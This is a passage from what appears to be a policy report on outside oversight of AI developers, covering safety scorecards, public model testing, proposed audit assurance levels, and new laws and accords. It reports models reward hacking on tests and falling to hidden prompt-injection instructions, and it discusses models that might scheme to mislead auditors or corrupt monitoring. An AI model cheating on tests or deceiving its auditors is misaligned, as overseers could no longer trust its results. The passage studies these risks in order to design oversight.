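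The Future of Life Institute tries to grade safety itself. It gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a survey of the companies. A panel of seven outside experts then gives letter grades in the areas they know, and each expert decides how much weight each indicator deserves. In its July 2026 edition the companies did poorly:

| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 (A = 4.0) |
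|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | no grade | F | 0.33 |

No company got better than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers its plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

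The survey lets companies answer questions before the panel grades them. Five of the nine did so, and xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index's first edition. Some companies have improved in ways the panel asks for, such as Meta and Google DeepMind, which published fuller safety frameworks. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that developers were updating these frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The laws probably influenced these updates more than the grades did.

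A scorecard can also reward disclosure more than safety. IBM earned its 95 partly by answering questions about energy use, data suppliers and costs. On some questions, Wan and colleagues also give the point to a company that says it lacks the information and names who has it. A company could score well on their index by frankly describing a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell a company with bad practices from one that says little about good ones, and it has to assume that official reports are true.

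Critics also have their own views. The institute gives credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Readers who oppose such a ban can reasonably discount that part of the grade. Some critics also take jobs at AI developers. Kevin Klyman, one of the main contributors to the transparency index, began a job at Google in October 2025. His colleagues say that they had finalized the scores by then and that one of them independently reviewed his work.

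### Testing the models in public

Critics who don't trust the documents can test the models. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes results on 17 tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Gray Swan argues that even a low rate is a problem, because agents get many chances to cheat in an ordinary day's work.

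iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google did best on a different test, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that a model reads. Within 15 attempts they compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. System cards rarely allow such a comparison, because each developer picks its own tests and runs them its own way.

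Gray Swan is not quite a critic who owes developers nothing. When it announced $40 million in new funding in May, it named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its services and promoted the fact that 11 recent system cards had cited it (Gray Swan, 2026). Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). In late 2025 he was chairing the OpenAI committee that can halt unsafe releases, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* OpenAI's model later came first in Gray Swan's test of cheating.

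Gray Swan says it funds its public tests independently and controls the findings. It developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose models did badly, so it evidently doesn't give every partner favorable results. Still, its ties to partners are a good reason to seek a second opinion.

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety had already provided one in October, with a test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates of 78% for Grok and 75% for Gemini. The two lowest rates were 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, neither of which is an OpenAI model. This isn't evidence that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI, since the tasks differ and the Center may have tested an earlier OpenAI model. Both testers found that Grok and some Gemini models cheat a lot. But Gray Swan's rate for Opus 5.5 was 4.1% and the Center's was 11%, so readers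 need to know the tasks to interpret either figure.

The tracker is only days old, so developers have had little time to respond. Kolter hopes it will start a "race to the top". But without an invitation, outsiders can test only the models a developer releases. Anthropic keeps Model 2 for internal use, so they can't test it, even though it is somewhat more capable than the models the company sells.

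### Legal protection for outside testers

Testing a model's safeguards requires asking it for things the developer forbids, such as help with a weapon. The developer may not be able to tell this apart from real misuse, and it can close the tester's account for breaking the terms of use. The tester may also fear a lawsuit. People who only read documents run little of this risk, and a company like Gray Swan can negotiate permission from the developers that hire it. The terms probably deter academics and volunteers most, and these testers tend to have the fewest ties to developers.

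The main proposed remedy is a safe harbor, in which a developer promises not to take legal action against people who test its models in good faith. A broader version would also protect the testers' accounts. Shayne Longpre and colleagues recommended such protection in 2024 and 2025. This led Wan and colleagues to add a question about it to the transparency index, which Longpre also worked on.

Researchers have paired this idea with coordinated flaw reporting, which software companies have long used for security bugs. A tester privately tells the developer about a fault, the developer gets a limited time to fix it, and then the tester publishes. With AI models, the tester may need to tell several developers, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

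Both proposals have drawbacks. Developers can object that criminals would also claim to be researchers, so a safe harbor needs rules about what counts as good faith. If the developer writes and applies those rules, it regains some control over its critics. Coordinated reporting delays critics, and a developer can use the waiting period to stall unless they are free to publish when it ends.

Developers have responded very unevenly. The transparency index has seven criteria for what companies do once a model is on the market, including whether they have disclosed a policy on legal action against good-faith testers, have a process for reporting flaws, and offer a public bounty for finding them. In 2025 IBM met all seven, OpenAI five, Anthropic four, Google three and Meta two. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none, so a tester who found a dangerous flaw in one of their models had no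 clear way to report it and no published policy on whether the company might sue.

Even a point on the legal question is weak evidence of protection, because the question as worded covers only whether a company discloses its policy. A company could disclose that it reserves the right to sue. Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer also say that they give outside researchers credits to use their models. The credits make testing cheaper, but a developer can withdraw them, so a tester who relies on them still has some access to lose.

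## The case for auditors who answer to the public

A dangerous AI model could harm many people who have no dealings with its developer. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients may never have heard of the company that made the model. They can't inspect the developer's safety evidence, and few of them could interpret it.

Invited specialists can interpret a developer's safety evaluations but work on the developer's terms, and outside critics see only what developers release. The case for a public auditor is that someone should have both a specialist's access and a duty to the people at risk.

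### Lessons from older kinds of audit

Raji, Xu and colleagues argued for this in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), before ChatGPT existed. They wrote about algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a flat or parole. Academics, journalists and campaigners had exposed some of the worst failures of these systems, and their work had led to lawsuits, recalls and redesigns. Yet most of the laws then under discussion relied on companies to audit themselves.

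Raji and colleagues thought this would fail even with honest staff. A company's own auditors mostly worry about its customers and regulators. The maker of a policing tool, for example, will study what the police need before it studies how the tool affects the neighbourhoods they patrol. Hiring a consultant doesn't necessarily help. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an outside audit, controlled its scope and publicity, and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the results.

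They then compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, ten of them run by third parties. Every scheme gave the auditor some access to confidential material. In six of the ten, including those for company accounts and organic food, the audited company chose and paid a private auditor, who had to be accredited. In the other four, a regulator chose the auditor. The audits of US nursing homes are perhaps the most thorough. Public inspectors regularly visit every home, read clinical records, interview people and disclose what they find.

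An auditor's access is less useful if the company can prepare for it. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner during inspection periods. An AI developer could likewise show an auditor its best-behaved model.

They warned that an audit may be no better than self-assessment if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences. They wanted a regulator or accrediting body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay, an idea supported by a randomized trial of pollution audits in Gujarat. They also proposed an oversight board to discipline bad auditors and a national incident-reporting system to help auditors decide where to look. Complaints about nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But people in poor areas tend to complain less, at least about matters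 like street conditions, so a system that relies on complaints could neglect them.

Public bodies can also fail to test for important problems. The US standards agency NIST tested face-recognition systems for years and measured differences between racial groups only after an outside project called Gender Shades had drawn attention to the problem. NIST found that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. It had all the access it needed, so public auditors probably still need outside critics to point out what they are missing.

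### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for applying these lessons to AI developers. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the most capable systems. The paper's 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim, include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, organisations that already test AI models or other products. These staff know the work well, but some of their employers would presumably gain business if audits became standard.

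Brundage and colleagues define an audit as two jobs, both of which need deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, such as that it tested the same model customers are using. The auditor also evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, which could come from the law, industry practice or the developer's own policies.

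The audit should cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons
- unintended behaviour, from deleting a user's files to escaping human control
- poor information security, including theft of a model
- harm that grows out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all the incidents except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. They left out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. They also concentrated on models whose weights stay private, and much of the plan therefore does not fit models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss.

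Their main change to existing practice is to audit the whole company. They describe four ways an auditor can be right about one model and still mislead the public about the developer. The auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unchecked. Someone may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. (R1's results with and without a filter show how much this can matter.) A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry them out in a larger system that splits the work into steps. The public product may be secure while the computers that store the model's weights are not, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

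A public auditor would study the models, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. Training a model uses a lot of computing power, so if hardware records show use that the company can't explain, it may have trained a model it hasn't disclosed. Such an audit would cover internal systems like Anthropic's Model 2.

### How sure an auditor can be

An auditor who spends three weeks with a model can support only much weaker conclusions than one who spends three years inside the company, so readers need to know which kind of audit took place. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), though they call their cost estimates very uncertain.

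| Level | Time and cost | Basis for the conclusion | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information, and the company's word | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
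| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, company records, staff interviews, and repeats of some company tests | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Secret training runs; faults in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
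| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The largest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, an auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but has to assume the company is not actively lying. At AAL-3, the auditor can detect most concealment. AAL-3 also has stricter independence rules. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report and can inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 draws on arms control verification, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

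They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, though they concede that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit.

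The plan's benefit to the public would be limited at first, because the two lower levels depend on the company's honesty. Someone who thinks a developer is competent but careless would learn a lot from an AAL-2 audit, but someone who suspects it of lying would learn much less, and that suspicion is one of the main reasons to want an auditor. Nobody yet knows how to do some of the checks that a better audit would need, which is a harder problem than the price. Even $5 million a year would be only 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the leading developers take in far more.

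An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each one to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes materially. Matters that change slowly, like company governance, might need a deep review once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would prompt its own review, and software would continuously monitor the models' behavior for changes.

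The auditor would choose the methods and could widen the inquiry along the way. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor would record the company's objections. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do. The company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

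### Building the profession, and what could go wrong

Hardly anyone does this work today, so Brundage and colleagues also propose how to create the profession. They suggest accrediting auditors in tiers, with extra certificates in fields such as biosecurity, and training academics to increase the number of auditors. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for parts of it. A nonprofit body, modelled on the board that has overseen US accounting firms since the Enron scandal, would supervise the auditors. It would set standards that the government approves, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors.

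They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and impose a waiting period on people who move between the audit firm and the company. They also don't want auditors to depend heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm could easily exceed that. They would prefer to end direct payment by the audited company altogether, and call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

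To create demand for audits, they suggest that governments require them when buying AI for uses such as health and defence. They also want governments to clarify which insurance policies cover harm from AI, because insurers that have to pay for such harm have a reason to ask for audits.

Brundage and colleagues are frank about the difficulties:

- *Quality.* Rigid rules invite companies to tick boxes, and loose ones let them shop for a lenient auditor. Rules of either kind can go out of date within months. They also acknowledge that nobody has agreed on detailed criteria for these audits.
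- *People.* Few experts are qualified, and many of them own shares in AI companies. An auditor could also face a lawsuit out of all proportion to its fee, and might sensibly turn down the riskiest systems. Some legal protection would help, but too much could leave nobody liable when an audited model does harm.
- *Adoption.* Careful developers would bear costs that careless ones avoid. Customers can't put much pressure on a company like Safe Superintelligence, which does not make selling products a priority. China produces many frontier systems and has little outside assessment.
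- *Technology.* An auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, and a breach can be as small as a memory stick with a model's weights on it. The information that would settle the matter is often what the company most needs to keep secret. Models themselves may eventually scheme to mislead the auditor.

Some proposed solutions to the last problem are ordinary, such as rewarding whistleblowers and placing auditors inside the company, where they would work like the inspectors at US nuclear plants. Others are experimental. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but they need too much computing power to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have piloted a secure environment that protects both the tester's questions and the developer's model, but only on small systems that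 no customer uses.

Better auditors would still be limited by the science of testing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results reveal much about a model outside the situations tested. This weakens every form of review, but it is a particular problem for auditors because the public is likely to read a clean report as a promise that the model is safe.

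### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues note that these two bodies have found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. Some developers have also let government testers see models' private reasoning and internal documents, while most outside evaluators get the same access as an ordinary customer. So public bodies can evidently do at least part of the technical work.

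The US and UK AI safety institutes publish their findings unevenly. In late 2024 they released joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, with results from hacking, biology and software tests. For many other models, the public has had to rely on a short passage in the developer's system card. The testing is voluntary, and the developer also decides what to do about a bad result.

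One proposal would make testing by CAISI compulsory in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a large gap in the proposal: CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore matter only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

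Brundage and colleagues would rather have private auditors do most of the auditing under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that no single institution should write the rules, enforce them and perform all the audits. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster than building a private profession from nothing, and more independent. The claim about speed seems right, at least if a government is willing to pay for the staff, since the two government institutes already exist.

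Independence is more doubtful. The US centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A state auditor doesn't need the developer's business, but it can come under pressure from politicians who want a particular model released or held back.

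### What the law requires

No government yet requires anything close to an AAL-2 audit. The arrangements that exist or will soon take effect differ as follows:

| | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who sees the report? | What follows a bad one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary if the risks call for it | Possible action under the AI Act, including fines |
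| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer, if it wants a reviewer | Whoever the developer and reviewer agree on | Nothing automatic |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | The developer, subject to rules on expertise and conflicts of interest | State officials; the public gets a summary and a redacted version | Possible fines if the developer has broken the law |
| White House accord | The company | A committee of the company's board | Nothing the accord can enforce |

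The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they search early and find nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable given how few evaluators there are, but it means that developers can go without independent review when evaluators are scarce.

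California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 53 makes certain developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to hire any. Accounts conflict on whether the RAISE Act requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that it requires one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to be covered. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a legal comparison of the three states' laws, describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first.

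Illinois passed its law in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Legal summaries differ on whether state officials get the full text. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says they do, while the first article mentions only the redacted report.

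The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since $3 million is only 0.6% of $500 million, bad publicity will probably worry a developer more than the fine. The developer also writes the safety framework that the law requires it to follow, though it must disclose and justify any material change within 30 days. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would require private auditors to make highly subjective judgments.

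California has regulated AI auditors before requiring any audits. Under two laws signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register by 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. Organisations can also apply for a higher, state-approved status. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that an audit may reduce a company's legal liability, which gives it a reason to buy one voluntarily.

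Days later Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing approved auditors inside frontier developers. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

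State AI laws may not survive. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). The principles of the FRONTIER Act, which is pending in Congress, include independent third-party evaluation, internal risk management and stronger corporate governance.

### The White House accord

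On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a one-page accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company would have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a committee of independent board members to receive the reports.

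The Trump administration's support for independent audits was a real change of position. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their perceived ideology, including ties to the effective altruism movement. But the accord has no legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text states only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

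In 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that included testing partly by independent experts. ABC News' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* noted then that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord is clearer about who gets the auditor's report, but it still lets the company choose the auditor. Reuters reported in October that experts had raised the same concern about Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing outside reviews.

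At a meeting on December 3, the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they are also to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a first board committee review by the same day. The audits themselves have no set date. The auditors will thus start work up to a month before the companies have to settle the standards for the controls being audited, and a board could review compliance without an audit report.

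The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and set standards together. Auditors could then check the companies against the same standards, but Crowell & Moring warn that this cooperation may raise antitrust concerns, since private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The government might still add some enforcement. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the beginning of February 2027.

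## How many errors do reviewers from the same field catch?

The people best placed to find errors in AI developers' safety evaluations and model cards mostly come from one small field. Scientific journals have long relied on reviewers from the same field, and some editors have tested them by putting mistakes into papers and counting how many the reviewers reported. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a system card or risk report, so the journal experiments are the nearest evidence.

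### Planted errors

The average reviewer in these experiments reported roughly a quarter to a third of the serious errors.

William Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a paper on a made-up trial of a migraine drug, with 10 major and 13 minor errors, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors, and 68% missed that the results didn't support the conclusions. That same year, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. According to a survey of research, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 16% of them found none.

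*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest trial, in which 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, each received three papers containing nine major and five minor errors in their methods. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They caught biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, most often. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

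These counts probably understate what reviewers notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unwittingly took part in one *BMJ* experiment. She recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more flaws if the editors wanted, but they never asked. She thought many reviewers would have done the same, and that the experimenters had treated a matter of judgement as a technical exercise in spotting errors.

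This is a good reason not to treat 2.58 out of nine as the limit of what experts can see. But it doesn't explain why reviewers who were willing to let the papers through found fewer errors than those who rejected them. Stopping at three flaws also makes sense only because an editor can reject the paper. A developer given a list of three flaws can fix those and publish the document with the others still in it, so a risk report's reviewer has to be more thorough than Greenhalgh needed to be.

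### Two committees judging the same papers

The planted-error trials tested reviewers one at a time, but journals and conferences combine several opinions. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tested whole committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, each of which normally had at least three reviewers per paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

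| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other turned down | about half | 50.6% |

Much of the disagreement in the last row, which makes peer review look almost random, was about taste. NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so many papers fall near the cutoff. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior committee members about papers on which the committees had disagreed, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have been either accepted or rejected. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was personal opinion. Such inconsistency matters much less for risk reports, because they don't compete for a limited number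 of places.

In some of the 2021 disagreements, one committee found an incorrect proof, a faulty method or very similar earlier work that the other missed. The organisers considered the flaws fatal in four papers that one committee had accepted, so they rejected those papers.

Reviewers could also flag a paper for an ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three were on both lists. This is probably the closest NeurIPS came to asking reviewers whether research was dangerous, and it shows how little they agree when they aren't sure what to flag.

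More agreement between the committees would not necessarily have meant better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both had chosen papers by the number of references, their decisions would have been consistent but wrong.

### How much another reviewer helps

Suppose each reviewer finds a given error with probability *p*, independently of the others. One reviewer then misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* reviewers miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

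In the first *BMJ* paper, the chance that a reviewer catches a given error is *p* = 2.58/9, or about 0.29. At that rate, three reviewers would all miss an error about 36% of the time (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71). A journal would need nine reviewers to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

Real reviewers are likely to do worse, because people who trained in the same field tend to share assumptions. Suppose two of the nine errors depend on an assumption that no reviewer in the field questions. To find 2.58 errors on average, a reviewer must then find each of the other seven with probability 2.58/7, or about 0.37. The share of errors that *n* reviewers all miss becomes 2/9 + 7/9 × 0.63ⁿ.

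| Reviewers | Errors missed if reviewers are independent | Errors missed if all share a blind spot for two of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 42% |
| 5 | 18% | 30% |
| 9 | 5% | 23% |

The columns start at the same figure, so an editor can't detect the blind spot from reviewers' average individual score. With nine reviewers, the true miss rate is nearly five times what the simple formula predicts, and adding more reviewers from the same field would never bring it below 22%.

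Errors that are merely hard to find have a similar effect, because each new reviewer mostly finds the easy ones again.

The blind spot for two errors in nine is hypothetical, but some evidence suggests that reviewers are worse at questioning their field's assumptions than at finding errors within a study. Schroter and colleagues (2008) warned editors that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur rated the published reviews of 12 papers from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4.5 for dealing with errors in the study itself and 2 for dealing with errors in the beliefs behind it, such as the belief that a diagnostic category makes sense. This is a small study by one author using his own rating scale, so it is only suggestive.

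Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic's list of eight routes to disaster applies to reviewers too. Several evaluators could carefully check every route on the list and all miss one that was left off.

### Names, publicity, training and checklists

Journals have tried to make reviewers more careful by removing their anonymity, without much success. Godlee and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to sign their reports and hid the authors' names from others. Reviewers found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses, depending on the group. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (1999), van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues randomly chose which reviewers' names to reveal to the authors, and this made no significant difference to quality either. In a 2010 trial at the *BMJ*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans told some reviewers that their signed reports might appear on the journal's website.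 Those reviewers spent longer on their reports but didn't write noticeably better ones.

There may be other good reasons to publish reviews of AI safety documents, but these trials give little reason to expect that publicity will help reviewers find more errors. But the reviewers in the trials had little to lose from a poor review, and a firm that depends on its reputation for future audits might respond more strongly.

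*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) found that reviewers who had attended a workshop or used a self-teaching package caught about three major errors, slightly more than the 2.13 caught by untrained reviewers. Six months later the benefit had gone. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a lot between trials.

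Good reviewers are also hard to pick in advance. According to *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, academic rank, formal research training and grant funding don't predict who will review well. This is a problem for plans to accredit AI auditors, because accreditors will be tempted to rely on similar qualifications. Testing how well candidates find known errors would probably be a better guide.

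Checklists look more promising. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a study of 119 researchers who had never reviewed a randomized trial. Each used an online tool to check one manuscript for incomplete reporting in eight areas and for a change in the main outcome. On average, they judged 6.39 of the nine items correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review. But they had a much narrower job than the usual reviewers, which was to notice when a paper left out something it should have included. A reviewer with a list of required items can also notice omissions in a developer's model card without being a leading expert.

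### Readers with the data or a reason to look

Most journal reviewers see the finished paper but not the data behind it. In 2021, John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, reported on 526 trials submitted to the journal. He judged that 44% of the 153 trials for which he had individual patient data contained false data, compared with 2% of the other 373. The journal didn't request data at random, so part of the gap probably reflects which trials it asked about. But a summary table can easily hide copied or invented rows, which someone checking the spreadsheet may notice.

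Carlisle checked papers before publication, whereas *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 papers that had already passed peer review and been published at NeurIPS and two other leading machine-learning venues. The researchers used a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to look only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers checked 316 of the flagged items themselves and confirmed that 263 (83%) were mistakes.

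Most of the mistakes were minor, but in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, the checker flagged at least one that might change a result or mislead a reader. Bianchi and colleagues found these mistakes without private data, by checking every formula, which a reviewer with several papers to finish usually has no reason to do.

Outside critics of AI developers also have a motive to look for errors but lack the data, while an invited reviewer may get the data but have less motive. A reviewer would need both to find an error like the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey.

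### AI reviewers

AI tools can do some of the checking that human reviewers lack the patience for, and several research teams have repeated the planted-error experiment on them. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, tested a system they built for AAAI, a large AI conference. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested 12 systems on recent preprints. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested general models and two commercial review tools. Bianchi and colleagues also planted errors to test their checker.

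| | Field | Planted errors | Share found by the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | AI | 90 | 60% |
| Biswas and colleagues | AI | 783 | 64% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 177 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 180 | 81% |
| Litvak | Psychology | 100 | 71% |

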